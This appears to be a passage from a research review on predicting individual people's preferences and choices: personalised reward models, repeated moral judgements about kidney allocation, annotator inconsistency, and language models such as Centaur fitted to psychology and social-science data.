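The strongest results for personalisation come from simulations. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and simulated people who either liked or disliked each one. They trained a model on some of these people's choices without giving it the features, then adapted it to 500 new people. After ten comparisons from each, it predicted about 70% of their choices, more than a model that made the same predictions for everyone. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

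The advantage grew as the simulated people became more varied. When each person was equally likely to like or dislike each feature, the average taste was zero, so a population-only model had almost nothing to learn. This setting probably favours personalisation more than real data would, because RBD's population part alone predicted two-thirds of real people's choices.

Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of people. Each model had been trained on human choices, so it represented the average taste of a group. They kept only comparisons on which at least three of the eight or ten models disagreed with the majority, then treated each model in turn as the new person. After 50 comparisons, their method matched or beat the population-only model in most cases. In an application, however, people would largely agree on many comparisons, and personalisation adds less on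 those.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed a similar model and a way to choose its questions. The method picks the pair of responses about which its current estimate of the new person's weights is least certain. With questions chosen this way, the model predicted as well after about 15 answers as it did after more than 40 answers to random questions. Language models played most of the people in the tests, taking roles such as someone who likes concise and informal answers. PRISM had no prompts that several people had judged, so the researchers added simulated judgements to it as well. In these tests, personal rewards fitted to fewer than ten answers per person clearly beat a single reward for everybody.

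They also had 28 volunteers each choose between two responses to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and in the other 15 the volunteer compared a standard GPT-4o answer with a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that the method can produce answers people like, but not that it learned what distinguishes one volunteer from another. If most of them liked more detail, for example, adapting the answers to the average volunteer might have worked just as well. Showing volunteers answers adapted to someone else's weights would have tested this.

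Both groups worked at the same time as Bose and colleagues, and each used its own models and data, so the fault in LoRe's code does not affect these results.

### Small gains with real people

Two later methods predicted real people's choices slightly better than a population-only model. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each person as a task and learns starting values for the weights by the method that Xu and colleagues used for robots' rewards. The model then adapts to a new person by taking a small step from these shared values. Training also adjusts the basis rewards and emphasises people whose choices the model still predicts badly.

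*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates each person's tastes and how uncertain that estimate is. A network turns each comparison into a range of plausible tastes, and the method combines these into one range that narrows as comparisons accumulate. Each basis reward also has a range, and the method gives more weight to basis rewards whose ranges are closer to the person's. When the weight is spread over basis rewards that disagree about a comparison, the model makes a more cautious prediction.

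Both studies tested models on new people from PRISM and from a set of 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Study | Data | Population-only model | LoRe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
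| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |

On PRISM, LoRe did slightly worse than the population-only model in both studies, which suggests that the formatting fault did not inflate these figures. LoRe did slightly better than that model on the Reddit data, where Cai and colleagues had 50 comparisons from each new worker. The new methods beat the population-only model on both datasets, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues had a larger gain, from 90.5% to 95.1%, with simulated people whose tastes differed widely.

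Even the small gains may not come from learning about the person. Both methods also change how the shared basis rewards are trained, and neither study's tables include its own model without the personal step. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' lead over the best rival personal method was largest when the model had seen only one comparison from each new person. One comparison reveals very little about a person's tastes, so much of that lead probably came from better shared rewards, or from the rival overfitting to a single answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the cautious predictions with ordinary ones during training, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.1%, below that of the population-only model.

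Caution improved the predicted probabilities more clearly than the accuracy. On PRISM, averaged over known and new people, the population-only model's log loss was equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 0.50, the same as guessing. The equivalent probability for Lee and colleagues' model was 0.53. Whether or not better probabilities reflect personal taste, they help a developer decide when to ask a person another question.

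Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the tenth of new people on PRISM whom their model predicts worst. It averaged 37.9% for this group, compared with 36.1% when the researchers fitted each person's weights without a learned starting point. Luck could produce an average about this far below 50% even if these people's tastes aren't unusual. If everyone had ten test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each, the worst-scoring tenth would average about 37%. To find out whether some people are harder to predict, researchers would have to identify the worst tenth using some of each person's comparisons and measure the model's accuracy on others.

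### Adapting without refitting

A large language model can also predict a person's next choice from their past comparisons without changing any weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple version of this approach can fail for some new people, even with unlimited comparisons. They study a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a single simplified layer. It averages the differences between a person's chosen and rejected responses, then applies one fixed linear rule to that average.

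The average does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference, because it can never exceed 1. Suppose all pairs differ in one feature, by one unit. The average is 0.46 for a person who values the feature at 1 and 0.96 for someone who values it at 4. A linear rule that is right for the first person estimates the second person's value as 2.1, so it predicts that this person chooses the response with the feature 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

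Sun and colleagues show that adding response times removes the bias, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. They conclude that comparisons alone are insufficient, but their proof covers only this simple network. Unlimited comparisons do determine a person's weights if people follow the logit rule and the pairs are varied enough. The ordinary fitting procedure in LoRe or RBD would then find those weights, provided the basis rewards can express that person's tastes.

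## When the same person answers differently: surveys on kidney allocation

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. Kidney exchanges arrange swaps in which each donor gives to another donor's friend or relative. When several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, the exchange has to choose between them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used laypeople's moral judgements to break such ties. They asked each person about each pair of patients once. When later studies asked people the same questions repeatedly, many changed their answers.

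### Breaking ties with a survey

The researchers first asked 100 online workers which patient attributes should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. From these they made eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 workers judged all 28 possible pairs of profiles.

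A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled 8,092 choices gave each profile a weight. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got 1, an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003. Under the model, people choose the healthy 30-year-old over the one in remission with probability 1 / (1 + 0.24), or 81%.

Freedman and colleagues then simulated five years of an exchange that used the weights only to choose among the largest possible sets of swaps. The exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the weights, but with them it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. Almost all the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. The order of the profiles mattered much more than the exact weights, since evenly spaced weights from 1 down to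 0.993 led to nearly the same matches. The researchers call this a proof of concept and want doctors, patients and other stakeholders to help set the weights in any real exchange.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs reappeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, where the six pairs appeared twice per session. They defined stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose more often.

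When almost everyone agreed about a pair, people departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time. On the four pairs that divided participants most, they did so 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On each divisive pair in the second study, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers, compared with 9.1 on their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the changes either. The patients in each of the study's three divisive pairs differed in five attributes, but so did those in an easy pair with 99% stability.

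The stability of answers was most clearly linked to difficulty. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each attribute, and treated a choice as difficult if the two patients' total scores were close, rather than asking how hard it felt. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability on the divisive pairs. The logit rule predicts this pattern. Under this rule, a person chooses the higher-scoring patient 99% of the time when the gap is 4.6, but 86% of the time when it is 1.8.

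### How reversals limit accuracy

In one divisive pair, the first patient had waited five years and would gain 10 years of life, while the second had waited three years and would gain 20. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, so a model that predicts the same answer for everybody can be right at most that often. Average stability, the share of the time that a person gave their usual answer, was 86.4%. A model that always predicts each person's usual answer would therefore be right 86.4% of the time, and no model could do better without information about what changed between one occasion and the next. The true limit is slightly lower, because the researchers identified each person's usual answer from the same data. For example, someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would appear to have a stability of about 59% rather than 50%.

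With only two answers per person, researchers can measure how often the two agree, but this is not the limit on accuracy. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability s gives the same answer twice with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is 0.765 when s is 0.864. In general, if two answers agree a share a of the time, the highest possible accuracy lies between

a and [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

As with disagreements between InstructGPT's annotators, the limit is lowest if people reverse their answers only on questions where they are equally likely to give either answer, and highest if the reversals are spread evenly across all questions.

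The difference matters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of whether chatbot users prefer answers that draw on stored information about them. Ten users judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better, though some of the changes may have been to "about the same". The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among users it was not trained on, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate. By the formula above, however, the limit on the model's accuracy could be as high as 85%. The 73.9% is also imprecise, with a standard error of more than six percentage points, because it comes from 46 comparisons.

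The study tested its model only on strong preferences because slight ones were so inconsistent. This makes the data more consistent but discards close calls, which Boerstler and colleagues consider the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

### Inconsistency mistaken for disagreement

As in the rail example, one answer per person cannot distinguish a divided population from an inconsistent one. On the 52.9% pair, two people drawn at random will give different answers half the time. But if everyone has a stability of 86.4%, one person asked twice will do so 24% of the time, so nearly half of the apparent disagreement would be inconsistency within people. (Some participants were much steadier than others, which lowers the 24% to roughly 19%.)

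The mistake also distorts partial pooling. A team that attributes all the variation to differences between people will set the within-person variance to zero and predict that someone who chose the first patient once will always do so. If everyone's stability is 86.4%, the between-person variance is 0.13 and the within-person variance is 0.12, so a single answer should get a weight of only 0.53. The estimated probability that this person chooses the first patient again is then 0.78. Such inconsistency may partly explain why personal reward weights did not improve predictions of real people's choices in Community Alignment.

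In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) refitted the original survey with a mixed logit, using normally distributed weights on age, drinking and cancer. Whenever a new patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a random set of weights and used it to rank the patients who might receive that donor's kidney. The patients it matched had a median rank of 3.24 out of 8, compared with 3.66 when the exchange used a single set of weights. This improvement is unsurprising because the ranks came from the same random draws that guided the matching.

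The model can separate lasting tastes from errors that vary between questions, because each person judged 28 pairs. But people took the survey in one sitting, which lasted seven minutes on average, so a passing mood could affect all 28 answers. The model would treat the effect of that mood as a stable difference between people. An exchange that draws weights from this distribution might then allocate some kidneys according to respondents' passing moods.

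### Noise, unsettled preferences and changes of mind

How a model should treat reversals depends on their cause. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with a similar survey of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

The simplest explanation is random error. Careless slips can explain only a small part of it, because they would also occur on easy pairs, where stability was about 99%. More of the error must come from weighing two nearly equal options. In that case the person's reward function is fixed, and the random part of the logit rule already allows for reversals. Asking again and averaging the answers helps. With few answers, the model should pull inconsistent people's estimates more strongly towards the population average. Some people may be indifferent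 between the two patients, so a model could reasonably call the choice a tie, although Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent.

People may also form their preferences while answering. In the 2025 study, the more consistent participants relied increasingly on whichever attribute mattered most to them. If they were working out what they thought, a model should give their later answers more weight, but if they were getting tired and taking shortcuts, the early answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

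When a person has really changed their mind, researchers should count recent answers more heavily, or let the person's weights drift while penalising large jumps between sessions. They should also train on earlier sessions and test on later ones. A random split puts answers from after the change into the training data, so the test will not show how badly a model fitted to old answers predicts new choices.

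Keswani and colleagues found that the error of a model trained on the first session rose over time for the least consistent participants. Their regression implies that it rose by about four percentage points over the next four sessions. But at the start, the model's error was already about ten points higher for these participants than for the most consistent ones. Most of the extra error therefore looks like noise or unsettled preferences, although real changes of mind over months or years could be larger.

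### Annotators who may have no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations used to train language models do not record genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot. They count an annotator as inconsistent if the annotator's scores for two very similar items differ by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

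In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the others, the annotator may have had a good reason to score the replies differently.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which the request, the reply and the model were the same. They judged that the content gave no basis for a preference in 25 of them, including one in which an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as errors such as not reading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled view. The researchers based these labels on their reading of the content, since they had no direct evidence of what the annotators were thinking. The three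 scores for the reply to "Hello" might make sense if the annotator was scoring it each time against the other replies on the screen.

They recommend discarding answers with no preference behind them, improving questions that invite improvised answers, and training on the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency has a direction, in response to the suggestion that a more elaborate statistical model could absorb it all as noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and the paper reports that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

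This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a second measure of inconsistency, which is how much an annotator's ratings vary across different requests on the same theme. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will also appear inconsistent by this measure. Dividing the annotators in any way would also reverse some verdicts on requests near the cutoff. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

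### Stable averages of unstable answers

Averages over many people can be stable even when individual answers are not. If 289 people with a stability of 86.4% judged the 52.9% pair twice, the share choosing the first patient would typically differ by about three percentage points between the two surveys, enough to reverse such a narrow majority. But in the original kidney survey, people chose the top profile in 94% of its comparisons and the bottom one in 6%, and the smallest gap between neighbouring profiles was about seven points. Each of these percentages averages seven comparisons per person, so random reversals would probably not have changed the order of the profiles, which was what mattered in the simulated exchange.

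Even after averaging, random error makes majorities look smaller than they are. This preserves the order of the options but distorts estimates of how strong people's preferences are. On another of the divisive pairs, participants chose the more popular patient 71.9% of the time, with a stability of 87.9%. If everyone was equally steady, about 79% of them usually chose that patient.

Averaging also doesn't help when the same influence moves many people in one direction. Two of the PluriHarms requests were differently worded versions of the same question, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator rated the first wording 100 for harm and the second 0. The averages over 91 annotators still differed, at 80 for the first and 65 for the second.

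## Language models trained on some participants and tested on others

The kidney studies, like most of those above, fitted a model to one kind of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fitted a single model, Centaur, to data from 160 psychological experiments. They rewrote the records of 60,092 participants as plain text, creating a dataset called Psych-101, and trained a language model on it to predict what each person did next.

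### How Centaur was trained and tested

Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices from experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning. Each text records one participant's session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to make the participants' actual choices more probable, and passed through the data only once because longer training led to overfitting. The original model acts as a default, as the network pre-trained on a psychological theory did for choices between lotteries.

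For each experiment, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, including a version of prospect theory. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one experiment. The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average log probabilities converted into the equivalent probability of each actual choice.

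| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| New cover story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Altered task | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.15 | – |

In the second row, participants looked for treasure with magic carpets, whereas participants in the training data used spaceships. The third row covers a gambling task with three options. Psych-101 includes similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The specialised model, which the researchers had fitted to a two-option task, did little better than guessing. In the last row, people answered questions based on the American law school admission test. If these had five possible answers, as the real test does, guessing evenly would give each a probability of 0.20. Centaur did better than Llama on this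 task, but its probabilities may have been no better than chance.

### Predicting a person whose earlier choices are visible

Centaur has no data on a held-out participant during training, but it receives that person's earlier choices during the test. When it predicts someone's fiftieth choice, its input includes the first 49.

Seeing a participant's earlier choices can help a model a great deal in predicting the next one. In the earlier example of the divided commuters, half choose the train with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. A model with no information about a commuter can only predict 0.5. After three train journeys in a row, the right prediction for the fourth is 0.90, and a model could make it from those choices alone, without any information about trains. The specialised models had less opportunity to adapt to each participant, because the researchers gave each model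 one set of parameters for all participants.

Centaur predicts held-out participants' choices using their earlier ones, as partial pooling does. This is legitimate, but it means the results don't show how well Centaur would predict a stranger's first choice. Binz and colleagues provide some evidence on this from two experiments, one on lotteries and one on choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. When Centaur had to predict each response in isolation, it only matched the specialised models.

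Centaur was also tested in simulations where it received its own previous choices instead of a person's. In one gambling task its average score was 54.1, close to the 52.8 of human players, and in a planning task it reproduced the mix of strategies found among people. Centaur can therefore behave much like a population of participants without being given a real person's choices, at least in these two tasks, which were both in its training data.

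### Removing or changing the instructions

Two groups tested how much Centaur depends on earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it could beat the specialised models even without a description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models without the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, which appeared in a January 2026 journal issue, used the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They changed the text in three ways:

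- With only the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to press J every time, it also beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the keys the participant had pressed, it beat them on two.

Every change made Centaur's predictions worse than they were with the full text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

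The first two results are weak evidence for that. In one task, the remaining text describes a tree's leaves and branches and reports that the person rejected it and how many points it would have earned. A reader could work out the task from a few such lines. Also, Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the participant's record shows that they have not been pressing J every time, so a good forecaster would ignore the false instruction too.

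The third result is harder to dismiss, since a string of key presses contains no information about the task. Liu and Ding describe the problem as overfitting, but it differs from overfitting to the people in the training data. If people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, new participants will too, so a model that has learned this tendency will pass a test on held-out people. The model will have little basis for predicting a person's first choice, and its predictions may be wrong when new rules give people a reason to break the pattern.

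*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) objects more broadly that successful prediction does not explain how people think. It also reports that Centaur behaves very implausibly when given absurd instructions.

Binz and colleagues had not replied to questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

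Oh and Gobet (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. In one condition they kept the sentences and the participant's choices but replaced the details of what the person saw and what happened with generic words. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models don't rely on earlier choices alone. But the 75.7% may overstate how much they use the details. A model that only lacked information could still match chance by giving every option the same probability, so predictions worse than chance suggest that the unfamiliar wording also misled the models.

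### Similar on new people, far apart on new experiments

Oh and Gobet also compared the models on held-out participants and on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. Model size made almost no difference to how well they predicted held-out participants' choices. The eight models compared most closely had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and all assigned the choices people made an equivalent probability of 0.58 to 0.60. With enough added parameters, the smallest matched a copy of Centaur that Oh and Gobet had trained themselves.

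On the new experiments, the range was 0.36 to 0.45, and larger models did clearly better. All fourteen models beat the best untrained model, a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, on held-out participants, but only three beat it on the new experiments. The comparison is demanding because most of the fourteen were much smaller than the untrained model. Still, testing only on new people would have given a team no reason to prefer a large model to a small one. New tasks were also the harder test for flexible models in the study of 44 groups.

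Adding participants improved predictions less each time. Oh and Gobet trained their largest model on a sixteenth of Psych-101, then doubled the data four times while keeping all 160 experiments. The average log probability of a choice rose by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 with successive doublings. Together, these gains raise the probability of a typical choice by about 5%, for example from 0.57 to 0.60.

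In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants, and tested Centaur on the tasks it had not been trained on. On average, Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence that some of what Centaur learned carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't show which parts of the text Centaur uses.

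The same study added personal information to the text, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. Across the models tested, the effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The text also contained the person's earlier choices, which may already have revealed most of what the personal details could add.

### Predicting the rest of a study from a pilot sample

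Researchers often pilot an experiment on a few people before paying for the full sample. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, asked whether a language model trained on the pilot responses could predict everyone else's. Their dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million responses, mostly on a scale or yes-or-no, from 400,491 people in 210 American studies.

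Their model gets a person's demographic profile, the material the person saw and the question, but unlike Centaur, it gets none of the person's earlier answers. Predicting a held-out participant's answers is therefore much closer to predicting a stranger's.

The researchers set aside 40 studies completely. In the other 170, they kept half of the participants for testing and trained on samples drawn from the other half, ranging from 1% to 50% of all participants. They measured accuracy by how close each predicted answer was to the real one, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate. Training on 10% of participants raised accuracy on unseen people in the same studies from 71% to 75%. This gain is modest, but random answers score about 61% on this measure, so the starting accuracy was only about 10 points above random. Training on more than 10% of participants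 made little further difference.

The median study had about 1,950 participants, so a 10% pilot would have about 195. However, the researchers trained each model on the pilots from all 170 studies together, about 32,000 people in total. A team with data from only one such pilot may see a smaller gain.

Kolluri and colleagues suspect that accuracy levelled off because their models were small. Disagreement between people could produce the same plateau. Suppose that answers to a question typically differ from the average by 25% of the scale, and that a study divides its 195 pilot participants among six conditions (versions of the material that different people see). Predicting a new person's answer from their condition's pilot average gives a typical error of 25.4% of the scale. With five times as many participants, the error is still 25.1%. But experiments are usually meant to measure the difference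 between conditions, and the standard error of that difference falls from 6.2% to 2.8% of the scale. A pilot can therefore be large enough to predict individuals about as well as possible but too small to show whether a treatment works.

### Individual answers and the spread of answers

Kolluri and colleagues scored the models on the 40 unseen studies by accuracy and by Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution. The table shows results for models trained on all participants in the other 170 studies.

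| Source of answers | Accuracy (%) | Distance from real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no fine-tuning | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on people's answers | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by DPO | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

In the DPO version, the model learned to prefer a person's real answer to one given by somebody with a different profile, and this gave the best accuracy. Training directly on people's answers matched the distribution best but made individual predictions worse than before.

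The two goals conflict whenever people with the same profile disagree. Suppose a third of them answer 3, a third 4 and a third 5 on a seven-point scale. A model that always predicts 4 is 89% accurate but shows none of the disagreement. A model that draws its answers from the true distribution gets the spread right but is only 85% accurate. The first model would be more useful for predicting one customer's answer, and the second for simulating a survey.

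Answers were easier to predict for new conditions than for new questions. Training on people's answers reduced the distance for another model, Llama 3 8B, from 0.219 to 0.077 when the researchers held out a quarter of the conditions, and from 0.224 to 0.125 when they held out a quarter of the questions. Many treatments change opinions only slightly, so a model trained on answers to a question under several conditions may be able to predict the answers under a new condition just by repeating them.

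### Instructions that fit one game too closely

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, left the language model unchanged and looked for instructions that make GPT-4o behave like people. They warn that instructions can overfit too. Suppose that people dividing $20 with a stranger give away between $6 and $9. An instruction to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 fits these people and will fit any held-out people who divide $20, but it fails when the sum is $5. An instruction to be self-interested but fair could work for both sums. Manning and Horton call the first instruction's error overfitting to the whole process that generated the data, and a random split of participants cannot detect it.

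Manning and Horton chose instructions for a language model using one game and tested them on others. In the first game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should therefore request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote instructions for different depths of this reasoning and found the mixture that best matched the requests made by a sample of fewer than 200 people. Restricting the instructions to a theory of reasoning served as regularisation. Other instructions, based on historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types, sometimes matched one version of the game but failed on others.

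For the final test, the researchers defined 883,320 new games by varying features such as the permitted requests and the rule for the bonus. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 new people to play one game each. They had fixed their mixture of instructions months before these games existed, and because each person played only once, the model had no earlier choices to predict from. In the average game, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without the instructions. The ratio was 1.48 against an established model of limited reasoning, and 1.38 against the game-theoretic equilibrium.

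Manning and Horton drew the games at random, so they can extend these averages, with confidence intervals, to all 883,320 games. The intervals do not apply to other kinds of games.

### Profiles of behaviour in earlier games

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used most of these money-request games and two other families of games. In public-goods games, people decide how much to pay into a shared fund. In bargaining games, three people trade chips whose values are private.

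One language model read records of earlier players and scored each player from 0 to 10 on features such as how sharply they stop contributing after others behave badly. Another model then used these scores to play new games. The researchers chose the most useful features using one set of people and rules, then tested them on different people under different rules. In bargaining, for example, they chose features using games with two or three types of chip and tested them on games with four.

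The score measures how closely the simulated outcomes matched the distribution of human outcomes. A score of 0 means the simulation did as well as an uninformed guess, and 100 means it did as well as another sample of people.

| Game family | No profile | Best single feature | All features | Best general-purpose persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 18.6 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 | 50.8 |
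| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 37.1 |

A single well-chosen feature did at least as well as the full profile, and clearly better in bargaining. The features that helped most during learning also tended to help most in the test. However, which features worked best depended on the language model as well as the people.

These scores measure predictions about populations, and Na and colleagues do not claim to predict what each person will do. The result for money requests is also weaker than the table suggests, because the score pools games that share a bonus rule. A simulation can therefore get the overall frequency of each request right while assigning requests to the wrong games. When the researchers scored each game separately, the simulations without profiles did better than those with them. The profiles improved the overall mix of requests but not the predictions of how people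 respond to a particular change in the rules.

Profiles also transferred unevenly between families. Those from public goods and bargaining improved simulations of money requests, but the single-feature profile from money requests lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. Na and colleagues suggest this may be because a public-goods player leaves a history of contributions, messages and reactions to others, while almost everyone in the money-request study made only one choice.
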